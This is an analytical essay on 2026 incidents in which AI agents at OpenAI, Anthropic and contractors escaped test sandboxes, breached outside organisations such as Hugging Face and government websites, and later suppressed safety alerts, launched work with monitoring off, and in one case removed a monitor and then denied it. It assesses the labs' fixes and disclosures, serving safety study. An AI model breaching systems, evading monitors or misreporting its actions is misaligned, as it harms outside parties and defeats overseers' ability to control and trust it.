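| Monitoring | OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on other kinds of work | By checking which activities sent no feedback to anyone |
| Escalation | Staff who saw warnings didn't stop the test, and leaders didn't learn what mattered | By tracing who could pause it, and on what information |
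| Staffing | Security responders faced a problem that was partly about alignment | By asking what a responder needs to know at a weekend |

All three alarms went off at weekends. People answered each time, but they may have lacked the right expertise. OpenAI now says that responding to agents' behaviour can require alignment, safety and security specialists together. A security engineer can judge whether an intruder has got in, but may not recognise that agents passing notes in a test are learning to cooperate against the rules.

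OpenAI argues that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. When it replayed the records through its expanded system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what kind of attack the system had to catch. An earlier alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alarm on 27 June did not prevent the breach two weeks later.

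Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, called the incident the most significant test so far of the board-level arrangement that lets the Safety and Security Committee halt releases. That power was of limited use here because OpenAI had no plan to release the model that did most of the damage.

### What the investigators recommended

OpenAI plans to strengthen isolation, widen monitoring, do more alignment work during training, and clarify its procedure for incidents. It wants several independent barriers around risky work. It also intends to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

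The most useful change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June responders let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI was also building a system to end tests automatically if the people on call didn't respond.

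METR couldn't assess any of this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, response and planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR's main recommendation is for independent researchers in future investigations to trace misbehaviour to its root causes, including the training that reinforced it, and to judge whether a lab's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

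METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free access to the company's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR stated that nothing else important to the conclusions had been removed except where the text said so. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its findings. CrowdStrike, a security firm engaged by OpenAI, helped validate key parts of OpenAI's account. The account of who decided what on 27 June and 5 July therefore still comes mainly from the company.

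### Three other cases

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The missing safeguard was a check before each run that the test environment was cut off from other people's computers. Any standard hazard review would include this check, because a misconfigured sandbox is among the most obvious ways for such a test to go wrong. Somebody also needed to monitor where the agents' traffic was going, so that one configuration mistake didn't lead straight to a breach.

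Anthropic has also said that Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that these actions prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

Incidents involving Meta and Google took place at Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models. Contracted tests need a clear division of responsibility, because the lab may know more about the model while the contractor knows more about the network, and each may expect the other to watch for trouble. An analyst using STPA would have to include both companies in the control diagram, not just the lab, to see whether the lab received the alarms and whether the contractor could stop the model by itself.

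OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro. The incident involved access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian authorities. The missing safeguard was a deadline for warning affected outsiders and a named person responsible for meeting it. A hazard review would cover this if the lab had listed harm to outsiders among the losses it wanted to prevent, because a late warning is a standard type of unsafe action. A review limited to the model and its sandbox would probably miss it. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack includes deciding who coordinates such warnings.

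None of these safeguards required new science. Wrong settings, unclear responsibility and late warnings are familiar problems in hazardous industries. Some other failures probably surprised people, such as hundreds of agents organising themselves, and METR notes that other companies' agents have set up similar message boards.

### Pauses and changes

Before OpenAI knew about the attack, it had paused one model because of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff with early access to a long-running model saw failures that the usual tests had missed. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited use. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents to Hugging Face. It had not applied what it learned from employees' use of models to models under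 test in time.

The later pauses were larger. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it said it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and tested them with attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. A significant number of other jobs also waited for staff to move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work.

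These measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, although it was a Sunday. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI set agents to break out of its sandboxes, and they found several more weaknesses. These findings helped persuade the company to cut off live internet access during frontier training. Its models now use stored copies of web pages and simulated sites instead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newer models' internet access two weeks earlier.

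Isolating models is harder than it sounds. In September an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten comments telling the company to just unplug its models. He explained that training uses many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that cutting data centres off completely would mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere, and doubted that this was worthwhile for one company acting alone. OpenAI found an easier compromise, which was to cut off the models but not the researchers. It did so only after two escapes, which suggests that the difficulty was partly one of priorities.

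Anthropic made comparable changes. According to its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product engineers are well suited to fixing problems with permissions and settings, which had caused Anthropic's incidents. They can't replace alignment researchers, and much of their new work would benefit an ordinary software company too, so we shouldn't count all 150 as additions to the safety workforce.

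On 28 September, while its own training was still on hold, OpenAI called for a stricter rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and incident investigation. The rule would apply even to models that are never close to release. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Publishing a safety case for that restart would have let outsiders see what standard the company was applying to itself.

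### Agents that weakened their monitors

Two more failures, neither of them an attack, occurred within a week of the restart, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic safety alerts during an internal task. A researcher had told it not to post messages on Slack, the company's chat system, and it eventually treated safety alerts as messages. On 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then wrongly denied it when its user asked.

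OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October and said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents may not have understood why monitoring mattered, or they may have had some tendency to avoid it. OpenAI plans to compare how models behave in closely matched situations and to examine the models' internal activity.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring turned off. OpenAI was still monitoring the first agent, but not the work it had started. The organisational problem is that the agents could change how they were monitored, and a hazard analyst would object to any arrangement that allows this.

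Neither run stopped automatically, and OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately, probably because no harm had followed. But a disabled alarm deserves more attention than its immediate effects suggest, because it can hide whatever happens next. A good safety manager at a chemical plant would want to know the same day if a worker switched off a gas detector, even if no gas had leaked.

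OpenAI has updated the system that reviews its coding agents' actions to look specifically for attempts to disable monitoring. As of October, the company was still planning to require a safety case showing how it would monitor each category of work, and to automatically stop any work that fell short. This rule would be much stronger than the September guidelines, because a run with no valid safety case would end without anyone having to persuade others to stop it.

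### Whether the new rules are working

OpenAI's own later disclosures offer some evidence.

| What OpenAI announced | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Tighter isolation (August) | A model reached the internet on 20 September |
| Quick alerts, and a pause when staff can't rule out a real problem (August) | The September alert came within 15 minutes, and training stopped for 11 days |
| An aim to monitor all work in which models use tools (August) | Agents started some work without monitoring |
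| Faster public reports of misbehaviour (September) | OpenAI reported the two October cases after 17 and 14 days |
| Safety documentation before training continues (September) | A narrower plan in October, and a process OpenAI was introducing in November |

The response to alarms seems to have improved most. In September, OpenAI took minutes to notice the kind of problem it had missed for days in July, and it stopped work even though the model had apparently harmed nobody outside. By November it had a central control that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control would have made little difference on 27 June, when nobody gave the order, but it should prevent another delay like the nine days it took to find every copy of the research model.

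Disclosure became faster too. In September OpenAI published six earlier cases of misbehaviour, including one in which a model had used someone's exposed access key without permission. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* shows that the company had discovered that case on 25 May, nearly seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the public waited more than three months to hear of it. Under a new framework, any employee can flag a case for publication and technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The October report suggests that OpenAI is using the framework. However, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that month may have made other employees more cautious about flagging cases.

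Isolation and monitoring coverage have a worse record. Both failed again within weeks of OpenAI saying it was strengthening them. The company deserves some credit for disclosing this, and these admissions are more believable than its reported successes because they were embarrassing to publish. OpenAI is the only source for its claims about the 15-minute alert, the 35-second control and the replay of the July attack.

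The labs' record therefore supports part of the case for learning from failure. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents, accepted costly delays and moved people to the work that needed doing. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and has promised significantly more computing power for monitoring. It gave no figure that outsiders could check, unlike the 20% it once promised Superalignment, which they could check at least in principle.

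The biggest changes came only after agents had broken into other organisations, whose staff had to clean up after a test they had never agreed to join. OpenAI had smaller failures to learn from in May and June. It had an alarm, a team that noticed the message board and a record of models using access they weren't permitted to use. A high-reliability organisation would have treated those as reasons to stop. The October cases are a second chance to do so, because the agents disabled monitors but no further harm has been reported.

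METR may provide the first independent evidence, because its work as an outside evaluator at OpenAI will cover monitoring as well as alignment. If it can publish how often serious alerts led to a pause, outsiders will be able to judge whether staff now stop work when they aren't sure it is safe.
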